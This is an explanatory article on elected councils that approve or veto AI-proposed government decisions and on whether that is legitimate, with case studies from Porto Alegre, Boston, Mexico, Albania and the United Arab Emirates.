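# Elected councils that approve or veto AI-proposed government decisions, and whether the arrangement is legitimate

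## What it means for an elected council to ratify AI proposals

Ratification of AI proposals is a form of government in which an AI system works out what the state should do and an elected council votes on whether to do it. The council may be a city council, a parliament or any other elected assembly. The AI might propose a budget, a building plan or a new bus network, but nothing takes effect until the council approves it. In general, a body ratifies a proposal when it votes to give legal force to something it did not write. Parliaments have long done this with treaties and with budgets that ministers bring to them, but having an AI write the proposals is new.

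The idea belongs to a family that scholars call government by algorithm, or algocracy. Its early members left computers in an advisory role: between 1971 and 1973 the Chilean government built Project Cybersyn, a network that was supposed to help officials manage the national economy. Machines have since moved closer to the text of the law itself. The city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an AI-written law in 2023, the first of its kind according to the technologists Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*

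Having an elected council ratify AI proposals is attractive because it divides the labour. A machine can read every planning file in a city, while the council has the mandate from voters that the machine lacks. The council's vote also seems to address a common worry about the loss of human accountability, which *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) lists among the ways AI could threaten the foundations of democracy. If councillors must approve each proposal, someone whom voters can remove is answerable for it. The value of that accountability depends on what happens before and after the vote.

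### From objective to decision

Take an invented city that has to run its buses on a smaller budget, and that asks an AI system for a plan.

Someone first has to give the system an objective. "Carry as many passengers as the money allows" leads to frequent buses on a few busy roads, while "Leave nobody more than 500 metres from a stop" leads to infrequent buses everywhere. Data can't settle which is better, because the choice is about whom the buses are for. A council that writes the objective itself has made the largest political choice before any proposal arrives. If the transport department or the software supplier writes it, the council may never vote on that choice.

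The AI then gathers ticket records, traffic counts, census data and complaints. Gaps in the data affect the plan without anyone deciding that they should. For instance, ticket records cover only people who ride, so they omit a cleaner who stopped riding when the late bus ended.

The system then drafts a plan to close 12 of the city's 60 routes and double the frequency on 9 others, and it gives reasons. But a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any plan, and the justification may not describe the calculation that produced the plan. To judge the plan itself and not just the argument for it, councillors need the data, the alternatives that the system discarded, and probably their own advisers who can redo the calculations.

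The AI's plan gains legal force if the council votes for it; otherwise the existing policy, or status quo, stays in force. Councillors who dislike the plan may still vote for it if they think the status quo would be worse. For example, if the old timetable costs more than the new budget allows, rejecting the plan in March may mean that the money runs out in October.

Finally, the transport office or the AI carries out the decision. An approved plan always leaves details open. If the AI that proposed the plan also runs the timetable from day to day, small adjustments that the council never votes on can add up to a different network from the one it approved.

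In the simplest arrangement, the council can veto a proposal but cannot replace it. Agenda-setting power, the influence that comes from choosing which proposals go to a vote, lies outside the council. Much of it belongs to the people who chose the AI's objective and data, rather than to the AI.

### How the design can vary

The rules around a council's vote matter so much that two cities could both claim that their councils ratify AI proposals and still be governed quite differently.

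The best-known variation is whether the council may amend a proposal. An open rule lets it make changes before voting, while a closed rule only lets it accept or reject the proposal as it stands. Under a closed rule, a councillor who likes eleven of twelve proposed bus route closures but thinks the twelfth would be a disaster has no good vote. An open rule lets the council keep the twelfth route, but the parts of an optimised plan depend on one another, and the plan may already use that route's buses elsewhere. The council will need someone to work out how the amendment affects the rest of the plan, and the quickest way to do that is to use the AI that proposed it.

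A council can also ask for several proposals instead of one. If it receives three bus plans that balance busy corridors and outlying districts differently, it can see the choice between objectives that a single plan would hide. But whoever selects the options can still limit the council's choice. If one plan is sensible and the other two are absurd, the council has about as much freedom as if it had received the sensible plan alone.

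A council can approve proposals expressly or by silence. With express approval, a proposal takes effect only if a majority votes for it. With approval by silence, it takes effect unless the council objects within a set time, such as 30 days. The council has the same legal power to stop a proposal in both cases, but approval by silence puts the burden on opponents, who must notice a problem, find time to raise it and gather a majority before the deadline.

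Councils that receive too many proposals to review tend to let them pass without comment or to adopt general mandates. A council that sits for 200 hours a year and receives 2,000 proposals has six minutes for each. It could instead vote once a year on an objective and some limits (no fare rise above inflation, no district without a bus) and let the AI act freely within them. This does not necessarily weaken the council, because in exchange for its say over individual actions it gains a vote on the objective, which a council that approves plans one at a time may never get. The danger is that councillors may word the limits too loosely, or that no one may be able to foresee what a capable system will do within them.

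The council's control over the AI also depends on whether it can revoke the AI's role or replace the system with another. If it can only veto, it can stop one plan, but the same system will produce the next, which may have the same fault. If it can also remove the system, its relationship to the AI is roughly that of a parliament to a government it can dismiss. The council can lose this power in practice while keeping it in law, for example when a city has let its human planners go and would have no plans if it switched the system off.

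### Drafting, proposing, and who does the approving

Under this design, an AI proposes the substance of a decision, but many reports of AI in lawmaking describe a more modest role, drafting the wording after a politician has decided what a law should do. Schneier and Sanders write that 20 percent of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using AI by the end of 2024 and another 40 percent were considering it, and that the French government had built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. Nearly all of this is presumably help with drafting and reading. Schneier and Sanders defend a version of such help, saying they may prefer a legislator who turns principles into a bill with a trustworthy AI tool "under his exclusive control" to one who relies on lobbyists to write it.

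Politicians disagree about how much AI should contribute to lawmaking. Roberta Metsola, President of the European Parliament, accepts that AI can help draft amendments but insists that representatives stay personally responsible for every legislative decision, as Kitson reported in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (2026). A California state lawmaker wants to go much further, with a constitutional amendment that would bar the use of AI tools in drafting legislation, according to WCBE's *'AI is not the 4th branch of government'* (2026). Such a ban would also block harmless uses, such as tidying the wording of a bill whose author knows exactly what it should do. Requiring only that representatives take responsibility is too permissive, because a council could formally meet that requirement while approving every proposal.

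The line is blurry in practice. A politician who gives an AI system a one-line request for a law and files the result has chosen the topic but left most of the content to the system. A useful test is how much of the policy the politician could have described before the system wrote it.

Who approves the proposals matters just as much. An elected council usually debates in public, has to face voters, and includes an opposition with a motive to find flaws in a plan. Ministers in an appointed cabinet do not face these pressures in the same form, and they owe their posts to whoever appointed them. A single official who checks a machine's recommendations on benefit claims works without an opposition party, though claimants can often appeal the official's decision, which is harder to do with a budget. Evidence about officials can show a good deal about how people interpret a machine's advice, but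 little about what a hostile party group would do with it.

### Real approval and formal approval

All these arrangements are versions of "human in the loop", in which a machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. The term refers only to the person's place in the procedure, whether or not they do anything useful there.

A rubber stamp is a body whose approval does not depend on the merits of what it approves. The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that the human reviewer rejects or changes, does not reliably show whether a council is one, though people often use it for that purpose. Suppose an AI sends a council 100 proposals a year, of which 4 are bad. A careful council would reject those 4, while a careless one might reject 4 at random. Both would have an override rate of 4 percent, but the careless council would be a rubber stamp, and on average it would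 stop a bad proposal only about once in six years. A council that rejects nothing is not necessarily a rubber stamp, because the AI's operators may have asked councillors for their views beforehand and withdrawn the proposals that would have failed. In that case, the council influenced the decisions before the vote.

Finding out whether the council rejects bad proposals more often than good ones would settle the matter. That requires an independent way to tell which proposals are bad, and in politics people disagree about that. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors that anyone would recognise, or by studying tasks with a right answer.

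Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, is one way a conscientious council can become a rubber stamp. For example, a councillor might vote to end the night bus because the system rates the plan highly, even though the hospital has sent letters about its night staff. A related error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Councillors are sensible to defer to a system that is right more often than they are when they have no particular reason to doubt it, but on an ordinary day this deference produces the same vote as automation bias.

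### What legitimacy means

Even if a council reads every page of a proposal, its approval may not make the decision legitimate. Political scientists distinguish several sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' influence on a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair, open and accountable process between citizens' input and the results. Both were writing mainly about the European Union.

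The bus plan can score differently on input, throughput and output legitimacy. Its input legitimacy comes from the councillors' election and their vote, and is weaker if a contractor set the objective. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether residents could see the data and object in time, and on whether anyone has to answer for mistakes. Output legitimacy depends on how good the bus service is. The case for AI proposals rests mostly on output, and the council is meant to supply the input. Schmidt argued that more input can make up for weaker output, and vice versa, but that a bad process can discredit both, while a good one does not compensate for the lack of either. If councillors voted without understanding the plan, the process would be flawed, and better buses would not obviously fix that.

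For all these forms, perceived legitimacy is distinct from legitimacy as a moral claim. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, which is whether people regard a decision as rightful, but they cannot establish whether it really is. That depends on whether those who made the decision had the standing to make it and whether citizens have reason to accept it even when they lose. The two kinds of legitimacy are most likely to differ when people do not know how a decision was made. Schneier and Sanders write that AI has spread through government "largely without our notice or consent", and citizens who have never heard that a machine wrote their bus plan may think it rightful. Conversely, a plan that councillors tested hard for months may lose public trust as soon as people learn that AI wrote it.

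### Whether any country governs this way

As of December 2026, no country appears to have an AI that originates proposals across government and an elected body that must approve them. The nearest case is the United Arab Emirates, where ministers are appointed. On 2 September 2026 its Cabinet approved an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. According to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026), the assistants analyse policies and legislation, estimate the likely effects, compare practice abroad, make recommendations and follow up on what ministers decide. Two weeks later the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. The tools shaped discussion of major public programmes, according to The National's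 *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The council's members are not elected. Albania has had an AI "minister" for public procurement since 2025, but no elected body votes on each of its proposals.

Lawmakers are setting limits on government use of AI that stop short of forbidding this arrangement. A new Emirati decree-law requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and bars AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Its members accepted that AI can support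 lawmaking but held that it must never replace human political responsibility or lead to "purely automated political decisions", in the wording of EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). A council that votes on every proposal easily meets the requirement that decisions not be purely automated, but whether it preserves human political responsibility depends on how meaningful the vote is.

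Whether an elected council really decides on AI proposals is a separate question from whether its decision makes the result legitimate. Councillors might examine a plan with complete independence and still have a weak claim on citizens' acceptance, because a supplier chose the objective and kept it secret. They might also approve a year of excellent plans without reading them, which could leave the city better run than before, but by a government that nobody had meaningfully chosen.

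## Councils that have voted on machine-made proposals: Porto Alegre, Boston and Mexico

Votes in Porto Alegre, Boston and Mexico have each involved part of this arrangement. Porto Alegre's elected councillors voted on a bill without knowing that a machine had written it. Bostonians knew that a program had helped to work out their new school timetable, but the mayor had appointed the committee responsible for it. In Mexico, a program proposes electoral districts, political parties can respond with changes, and a council chosen by legislators votes on the map.

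### Porto Alegre's water-meter law

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a municipal law that would stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. His prompt, which Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives in English, also specified that the law should come from the legislature and not the executive. ChatGPT produced eight articles and a written justification within seconds.

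Most of the policy in those articles came from ChatGPT. Owners had to report a theft immediately. The department had 30 days to install a new meter, and if it took longer, the owner would owe nothing for water while the meter was missing. If the owner's negligence had made the theft possible, the department could charge for the meter. Rosário had asked for none of this, and the negligence clause weakened the protection he wanted. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he said of the chatbot in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished. He kept the exemption from water bills because he thought it was a good idea, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*.

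The council's legislative drafting section revised the text after Rosário submitted it, although press reports gave the impression that it passed unchanged. Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, wrote that Rosário put it to his 35 colleagues without making a single change. Rosário himself made none, and pasted the whole text into the council's electronic filing system. The city council, Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, has published the two versions side by side. The staff fitted the articles into an existing law from 1987, cut one that let the department write supplementary rules, and replaced "owner" with "user of the service", which presumably brings in tenants who pay their own water bills. They also noticed, as Rosário had not, that the justification broke off mid-sentence because ChatGPT had reached its length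 limit. His office then used ChatGPT to write a shorter justification, which the staff left unchanged.

The council's chief lawyer and a committee then reviewed the bill, but only for its legality. In Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), the lawyer left the merits to the members but noted that the bill would change the rule that users normally pay for a stolen meter because they have a duty to look after it, citing three state court rulings on the point. On 22 August the constitution and justice committee voted 7 to 0 that there was no legal obstacle. Rosário, the committee's vice-chair, was one of the seven, according to Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ* (2023). Neither of the opinions nor ChatGPT's justification includes an estimate of how many meters are stolen each year or what replacing them would cost. Rosário said he had asked the water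 department for help with the bill and never got a reply.

The full council of 36 approved the bill unanimously in October. The text in Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023) matches the drafting section's revision, so the councillors changed nothing. The mayor signed it on 23 November as Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). Six days later Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written the bill.

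### What the unanimous vote says about scrutiny

Unanimous votes were not unusual in this council, so this one does not prove that councillors will approve an AI's work without scrutiny. On 16 October 2023, members passed a bill from the mayor's side by 32 votes to none, according to the minutes in Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Ata da Nonagésima Sexta Sessão Ordinária* (2023). The same afternoon they amended three other bills, rejected a further amendment by 14 votes to 12 and postponed several debates. The council therefore worked under an open rule, which let members amend bills, and they used it when they cared about a bill.

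Rosário had also deliberately picked a boring subject so that his bill would pass. Hardly anyone wants to pay for a stolen meter, and the cost fell on a department that had no vote. The council would probably have approved the bill whether or not members examined it carefully.

The vote also can't be evidence of automation bias, because the councillors didn't know a machine was involved and so couldn't defer to it. They trusted a colleague, the drafting staff and the lawyers, as they presumably do with most small bills. That trust depends on the sponsor knowing why each clause is there, and Rosário didn't, because ChatGPT had written the bill. If a councillor had asked him why the deadline was 30 days rather than 15 or 60, he would have had no answer.

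The 30-day deadline was worth questioning. Under the law as enacted, a user whose new meter arrives on day 30 gets no relief, while one whose meter arrives on day 31 apparently owes nothing for the whole period without a meter. This may be a fair penalty for a slow department or a drafting mistake. It is a small issue, but one that a review of the law's merits would turn up, and the wording did not change from June to November.

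The unfinished justification is the closest this case comes to a test of the reviewers with a planted error. The politician who filed it missed the error, and the paid staff caught it. But the staff were checking form, and a half-finished sentence is easy to spot. Judging the merits was someone else's job, so they might not have caught a harmful clause written in tidy legal language.

### Whether councillors should know that a machine wrote the text

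Rosário deliberately kept ChatGPT's role secret. Had he revealed it, he told Jeantet and Savarese, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and he thought it unfair to residents to risk losing a good rule because of who wrote it. He also argued that councillors often copy laws from other cities, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws it finds online. The comparison has some merit, since aides and lobbyists write many bills that politicians put forward under their own names without disclosing who wrote them.

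But when a law is copied from another city, councillors can call that city and ask whether its water department ever met the deadline. A clause from a language model may resemble a hundred laws without matching any of them, and no one can tell whether "30 days" reflects how long it takes to fit a meter or is just a common number in legal texts. Councillors have a better idea of what to ask about a text when they know where it came from.

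Rosário's colleagues were mostly angry about the secrecy. Some felt duped, and João Bosco Vaz, a councillor from another party, called for the law's repeal and said Rosário should have talked to the others first. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council's president, at first called the affair a "dangerous precedent", because more complex laws with other kinds of impact might follow. He soon changed his mind after reading more about the subject and concluding that it was going to be a trend. The Wall Street Journal wrote that voters were delighted, but it quoted only one, a 21-year-old student who said he would take artificial intelligence over that of politicians any day.

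Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who had used ChatGPT to help write a bill about AI, took a position between Rosário's and Vaz's. He favoured letting people use ChatGPT to write bills if they disclosed it, and wanted its text to carry a watermark.

Nobody tested Rosário's prediction that the council would have refused to vote. If he was right, disclosure can lead councillors to reject a harmless rule because a machine wrote it. They would then be ignoring its merits, as they would if they approved every proposal automatically. Disclosure still seems the better policy, because councillors can't ask about a machine's involvement unless they know of it, and those who are prejudiced against its text can get over that by reading it.

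### Boston's school timetable

Boston's school district was open about using a computer program, and its plan collapsed within weeks. The city's public schools had opened at times ranging from 7:30 to 9:30 since 1990, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*. In 2017 the district wanted most high schools to open later, and the first reason it gave in Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) was sleep research on the benefits for teenagers. It also wanted to let younger children out before sunset and spend less on buses.

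These aims conflict because schools share buses. Suppose three schools need 20 buses each. If they open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 20 buses can serve all of them, but if they all open at 8:30 the city needs 60. To take a high school out of the 7:30 slot, the district must either put another school into it or pay for more buses. With 125 schools there are too many combinations to compare by hand, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an optimisation program on hundreds of computers. Arthur Delarue, one of the researchers, said it reduced the possibilities to a few hundred thousand, which could then be explored further to find the one that best suited the district's policy goals. The program looked for timetables that met goals people had set.

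The Boston School Committee, whose seven members the mayor appoints, gave the formal approval. It passed a new policy on start times in November 2017, according to a letter from the superintendent, Tommy Chang, in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* (2017). NBC Boston reported that the committee said it had taken into account more than 16,000 responses from residents and staff over 18 months. But the committee had approved a set of priorities, and families found out what those meant for their own school only when the district released the timetable in December.

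Older students stood to gain the most. The share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started after 8 a.m. would have risen from 26 percent to 94 percent, according to a newspaper article reposted in Parents' Coalition's *85 percent of Boston schools will get new start times* (2017). To make room for them, some elementary schools would have started as early as 7:15 a.m. (Chakrabarti and Bruzek, 2017). Those schools would also have finished early, leaving parents with ordinary jobs to find child care for a long afternoon. The plan gave new times to 105 of the 125 schools. Some parents at the other schools were also unhappy, including those at the Joyce Kilmer school who had hoped its 9:30 start would change.

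Hundreds of parents packed the committee's meeting in mid-December. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," one of them said, according to a news report that the parents' group QUEST collected. People had chosen the algorithm's goals, but the complaint had some merit, because an optimisation program sacrifices anything its users leave out of the goals whenever doing so improves the result. Michelle Wu, then a city councillor, wanted no school's start time to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. Programmers could easily add such a limit, but it would leave fewer ways to share buses. She also asked the district to be more open about the trade-off between staggered start times and transport costs, which would have let people see this drawback.

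Both sides appealed to fairness. Chang told the meeting that the district had tried to make the most equitable decisions for the whole school system, while QUEST published a statement that the outcome was not racially equitable and would probably harm families of colour. The committee had voted for a policy meant to correct inequities in the old start times, but the timetable, not that vote, settled which families should get up earlier.

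Chang wrote to families on 22 December that the district would not go ahead. The failure later contributed to his resignation, according to Best Practice AI, a website that collects examples of AI in use.

The committee's approval was valid, but it carried little weight with parents, partly because it came before anyone could object to a particular start time and partly because parents could not vote the committee's members out. Parents could press the mayor and the elected city councillors, but the councillors had no direct vote on the timetable. Councillors wrote that the change "should not come at the expense of elementary school students and their families", according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Wu, who could vote on the schools budget, went further and promised to vote against all of it if the committee went ahead with the plan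 as proposed.

None of this proves that the plan was worse than the old timetable, which stayed in force along with the inequities Chang had described. Most older students went on starting at 8 or before. The protest showed how strongly people who stood to lose from the plan felt, but the district had no comparable measure for those who stood to gain. A parent who faces a 7:15 start next September knows what is at stake and comes to the meeting, while a teenager who would have slept an hour longer may never hear about the plan.

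### Mexico's electoral districts

Mexico's National Electoral Institute also uses an optimisation program, but it lets objectors respond with their own maps. The institute runs the country's elections and draws its 300 federal districts, as well as the districts for the state legislatures. Its program builds each district out of municipalities and the small electoral sections within them. It repeatedly shifts pieces between neighbouring districts and gives each resulting map a score, where lower is better. The score rises when districts have unequal populations or irregular shapes. Further rules protect municipal boundaries and Indigenous communities and limit travel times within a district.

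A party that dislikes the map can submit a counterproposal, and the institute scores it in the same way. In an invented example with two criteria, the program's map gets 4 points for population imbalance and 6 for irregular shapes, while a party's map gets 2 and 9. The lower total wins. If the criteria count equally, the program's map wins with 10 points to the party's 11. If population imbalance counts double, the party's map wins with 13 points to 14, so whoever sets the weights decides which map wins.

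For this reason it matters that the institute's General Council votes twice. It first approved the criteria, the rules for applying them and a table that ranks them (Instituto Nacional Electoral, *Criterios y Reglas Operativas para la Distritación Nacional 2021-2023*, 2021), and only later approved the maps. The parties could take part before the first vote. The National Surveillance Commission, through which they oversee the electoral register, met on 19 July 2021 with one agenda item, a recommendation that the council adopt the criteria (Instituto Nacional Electoral, transcript, 2021). In August, party and legislative representatives attended a session of the council's own committee for the register (Instituto Nacional Electoral, *Versión Estenográfica de la Cuarta Sesión Extraordinaria*, 2021). At that stage a party could still argue about the criteria without knowing exactly which seats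 it would lose under a given rule. A presentation of the program's mathematical model was on the committee's agenda after the council had adopted the criteria (Instituto Nacional Electoral, transcript, 2022).

A March 2021 agreement by the Instituto Nacional Electoral (2021) refers to rules that allowed a more objective evaluation of the draft maps and the parties' proposed changes. The evaluation is objective in the limited sense that a party that wants a suburb moved must show that its map improves on the agreed criteria, and its rivals can check the arithmetic. The party does not have to say why it wants the change. If many maps score better than the program's, the party can search among them for one that also wins it a seat, and nobody could tell its motive from the score. The other parties are the main protection against this, since they can run the same search.

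The success rate of counterproposals would be a poor guide to the parties' influence, just as an override rate is to a council's, because a party can choose to submit only counterproposals it has calculated will pass, or can bargain with its rivals. In Colima, a small state on the Pacific coast, politics still had a part in the map despite the program. The national parties' representatives reached a political agreement on the state's local districts in 2022, which is the subject of *Del acuerdo político entre las representaciones de los partidos políticos nacionales* (Díaz López, 2023).

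The General Council's president and ten electoral councillors had the final vote in that round. The lower house of Congress elects them for nine years, normally by a two-thirds majority. Party and congressional representatives may speak in the council but not vote. Voters therefore have only indirect influence over the voting members, but none of those members has to win a seat under the map. In Iowa, by contrast, legislators vote on the boundaries of their own districts.

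The council approved the previous map of 300 federal districts on 15 March 2017, on a proposal from the institute's executive board (Instituto Nacional Electoral, 2022). Because the parties can dispute the criteria and drafts beforehand, final approval is little evidence of how the council would treat a bad map that every party liked.

### Control of the aim and power to change the result

In Porto Alegre, one politician chose the aim and a machine added most of the rules, but the council could easily have changed any of them. It could have removed the negligence clause, for example, without affecting how the rest of the law worked. Boston's timetable was much harder to amend, because a later start at one school takes a bus away from another. A parent who shouted "fix it" could not show what a fixed timetable would look like or what trade-offs it would involve. In Mexico, the parties can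 show this, because they must propose a change whose effects on the whole map anyone can score. Such a proposal takes more work than an objection but is also harder to dismiss.

This procedure may not work as well elsewhere. Mexican parties are permanent organisations with paid experts and an obvious interest in where boundaries run. Parents at an elementary school have neither the staff nor the software, and they have about two weeks before the holidays. A city that wanted to copy Mexico would probably have to pay for experts to work out alternatives for residents. It would also need agreed criteria, which are easier to find for electoral districts than for school hours. Most people, whoever they vote for, accept that districts should have similar populations, but there is no such agreement on how to weigh a teenager's sleep against a seven-year-old's.

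The cases also differ in what people were told. Porto Alegre's councillors could read every rule in the bill but did not know an AI had written it. Bostonians knew about the program from the start but could not see why their own school had been given a 7:15 start. Telling them about the algorithm did little good without explaining the trade-offs, and it may have done some harm by letting them blame the algorithm for choices that officials had made. Porto Alegre's residents had less reason to mind who wrote their law, since it spared them the price of a water meter. Their mild reaction is therefore weak evidence of how residents would respond to an AI-written law that imposed burdens on them.

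## National cabinets that use AI advice: Albania and the United Arab Emirates

Albania and the United Arab Emirates have both given an AI system a role near the top of national government. Albania's prime minister called his system a minister and promised that it would award public contracts, but its visible work has mainly been answering questions and appearing in videos. The Emirati system has only an advisory seat, but it is part of a much larger plan to use AI across the state. Officials in Albania and appointed ministers in the Emirates are supposed to approve the AI's proposals, so neither case tests ratification by elected representatives. Both cases can still show who controls an AI that advises a government and who is accountable for it.

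### What Albania's prime minister promised

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella to his Socialist Party in September 2025. Until then Diella, whose name means "sun", had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

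Rama said he would entrust the AI with all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. He promised this would make tenders "100 per cent corruption-free", according to Dawn. Albania does have a corruption problem. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites figures showing that prosecutors had brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials and that Transparency International ranked the country 91st of 182 in its corruption index.

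Rama promised that the AI minister would decide every tender. Taken literally, that left no proposals for anyone to approve. He had not explained what human oversight the system would have or how the government would stop people from manipulating it, according to ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI “Minister” to Fight Corruption* (2025).

### What Diella does in procurement

Later reports describe a smaller role, in which Diella assists at four stages of a tender and a human expert signs off on each one. That would make it an ordinary human-in-the-loop system. But Diella may not do even this much. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that, a month after the announcement, there was no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot". In May 2026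 Brojka wrote that, as far as anyone outside could tell, AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement. She considered the announcement political communication bordering on public relations.

Amendments made to the law in 2024, a year before Diella's promotion, allow four uses of AI in procurement but do not give it a general power to choose the winning bidder. Officials may use AI to help draft requests for proposals and to support electronic purchasing and auctions. AI may also automate the suspension and restarting of tenders when a bidder complains, and help monitor whether contractors deliver what they promised.

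Drafting the request for bids can matter as much as choosing the winner, though. Suppose a ministry wants ten ambulances and the request for bids requires a feature that only one dealer's model has. That dealer has won before any bids arrive. The expert who signs off the draft has to know enough about ambulances to notice the problem at that stage, because every later step can follow the rules.

Suspending a tender is an action rather than advice. Automating it is meant to remove the need for anyone to step in, which is hard to reconcile with an expert's signature at every stage. Brojka found the amendments permissive and general. They do not settle how officials should monitor the AI or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

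She also doubted that the technology would reduce corruption by itself. A system trained on past tenders learns from the corrupt ones too. If a road builder won contracts for years by paying bribes, its record looks like that of a trusted supplier, and the system may rate its next bid highly. The human expert then sees a high score that agrees with a decade of official decisions. Brojka proposes removing suspect tenders from the training data first, but this works only for corruption that someone has already detected.

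A procurement specialist whom Brojka interviewed was more hopeful. AI could prompt evaluators with detailed questions, or replace vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers, which are easier for a losing bidder to challenge. But as with Mexico's electoral maps, much depends on who sets the weights.

### Who answers for Diella

Diella never became a minister in the ordinary way. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing the 16-member cabinet had no line for it. Article 2 of the decree that appointed Rama instead made him responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The president's office explained that this gave the prime minister a specific function, on the proposal of the party that had won the May election, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*

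Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that when parliament met on 18 September 2025, Rama used his own speaking time to show a video of Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, because the decree put Diella among his responsibilities. The script defended Diella against the charge that it was unconstitutional. According to Dawn, it was unclear who wrote the script. Opposition members walked out. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction that left the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

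The arrangement at least makes Rama responsible for Diella's mistakes, so he cannot blame an independent minister, and voters know whom to punish. But this accountability is hard to enforce for small mistakes. A prime minister can dismiss a human procurement minister over one bad contract, whereas a parliament that wants to hold someone responsible for Diella's mistakes has to challenge the prime minister, whose party holds the majority. Members are unlikely to bring down a government over a mistake involving ten ambulances.

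Unlike software, a human minister can also be held personally liable. In February 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court ruled on a dispute over a criminal court's suspension of the deputy prime minister during an investigation. It held that a minister's immunity protects the free exercise of the office but does not exempt the minister from criminal law, according to the court's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026). With Diella, investigators would have to find the people who chose its data, wrote its instructions or approved its advice.

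Outsiders can learn little about those people. DW reported that by October 2025 the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Brojka sent AKSHI questions and had received no reply about procurement, monitoring or liability when she published her paper seven months later. According to Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026), the prime minister's office and agencies such as AKSHI supervise the system, and no parliamentary committee is responsible for it. The article recommends independent audits, parliamentary oversight and a public register of every AI system the state uses. The register would be the easiest place to start, since it would at least show whether Diella and the procurement system are the same.

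### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The opposition objected that Article 100 of the constitution, as DW described it, requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's members of parliament, said that the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become a legal act of the state. Thirty-nine of the party's members asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of two presidential decrees. They argued that the decrees created a new ministerial structure and gave Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law.

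The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed its announcement, which went through the possible grounds for hearing the case. The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but it found that the wording on Diella affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute. It can also check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that the case involved no officeholder whose eligibility it could check.

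The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. It described the virtual minister, Diella, as a computer program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. Diella is a tool for processing data in tenders, and it isn't a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

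The decrees stay in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The opposition lost largely because the court agreed that Diella is not a minister. The court also held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. On that reasoning, if Diella picked a winning bidder, the choice would not be binding until an official with the power to award the contract adopted it.

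The ruling excludes the arrangement that Rama announced, at least under the present law, but leaves open the one with human approval. It does not settle how carefully the official must review the AI's choice before adopting it, which is a matter for the general law on human decisions. An official who signs every file within a minute would apparently comply with the ruling.

### Where Diella stands in late 2026

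At Diella's first anniversary, AKSHI, the agency that developed it, was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency and is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. But it does show the weakness of the original promise, because even if a program cannot take a bribe, someone could bribe the people who maintain it and control its data and instructions.

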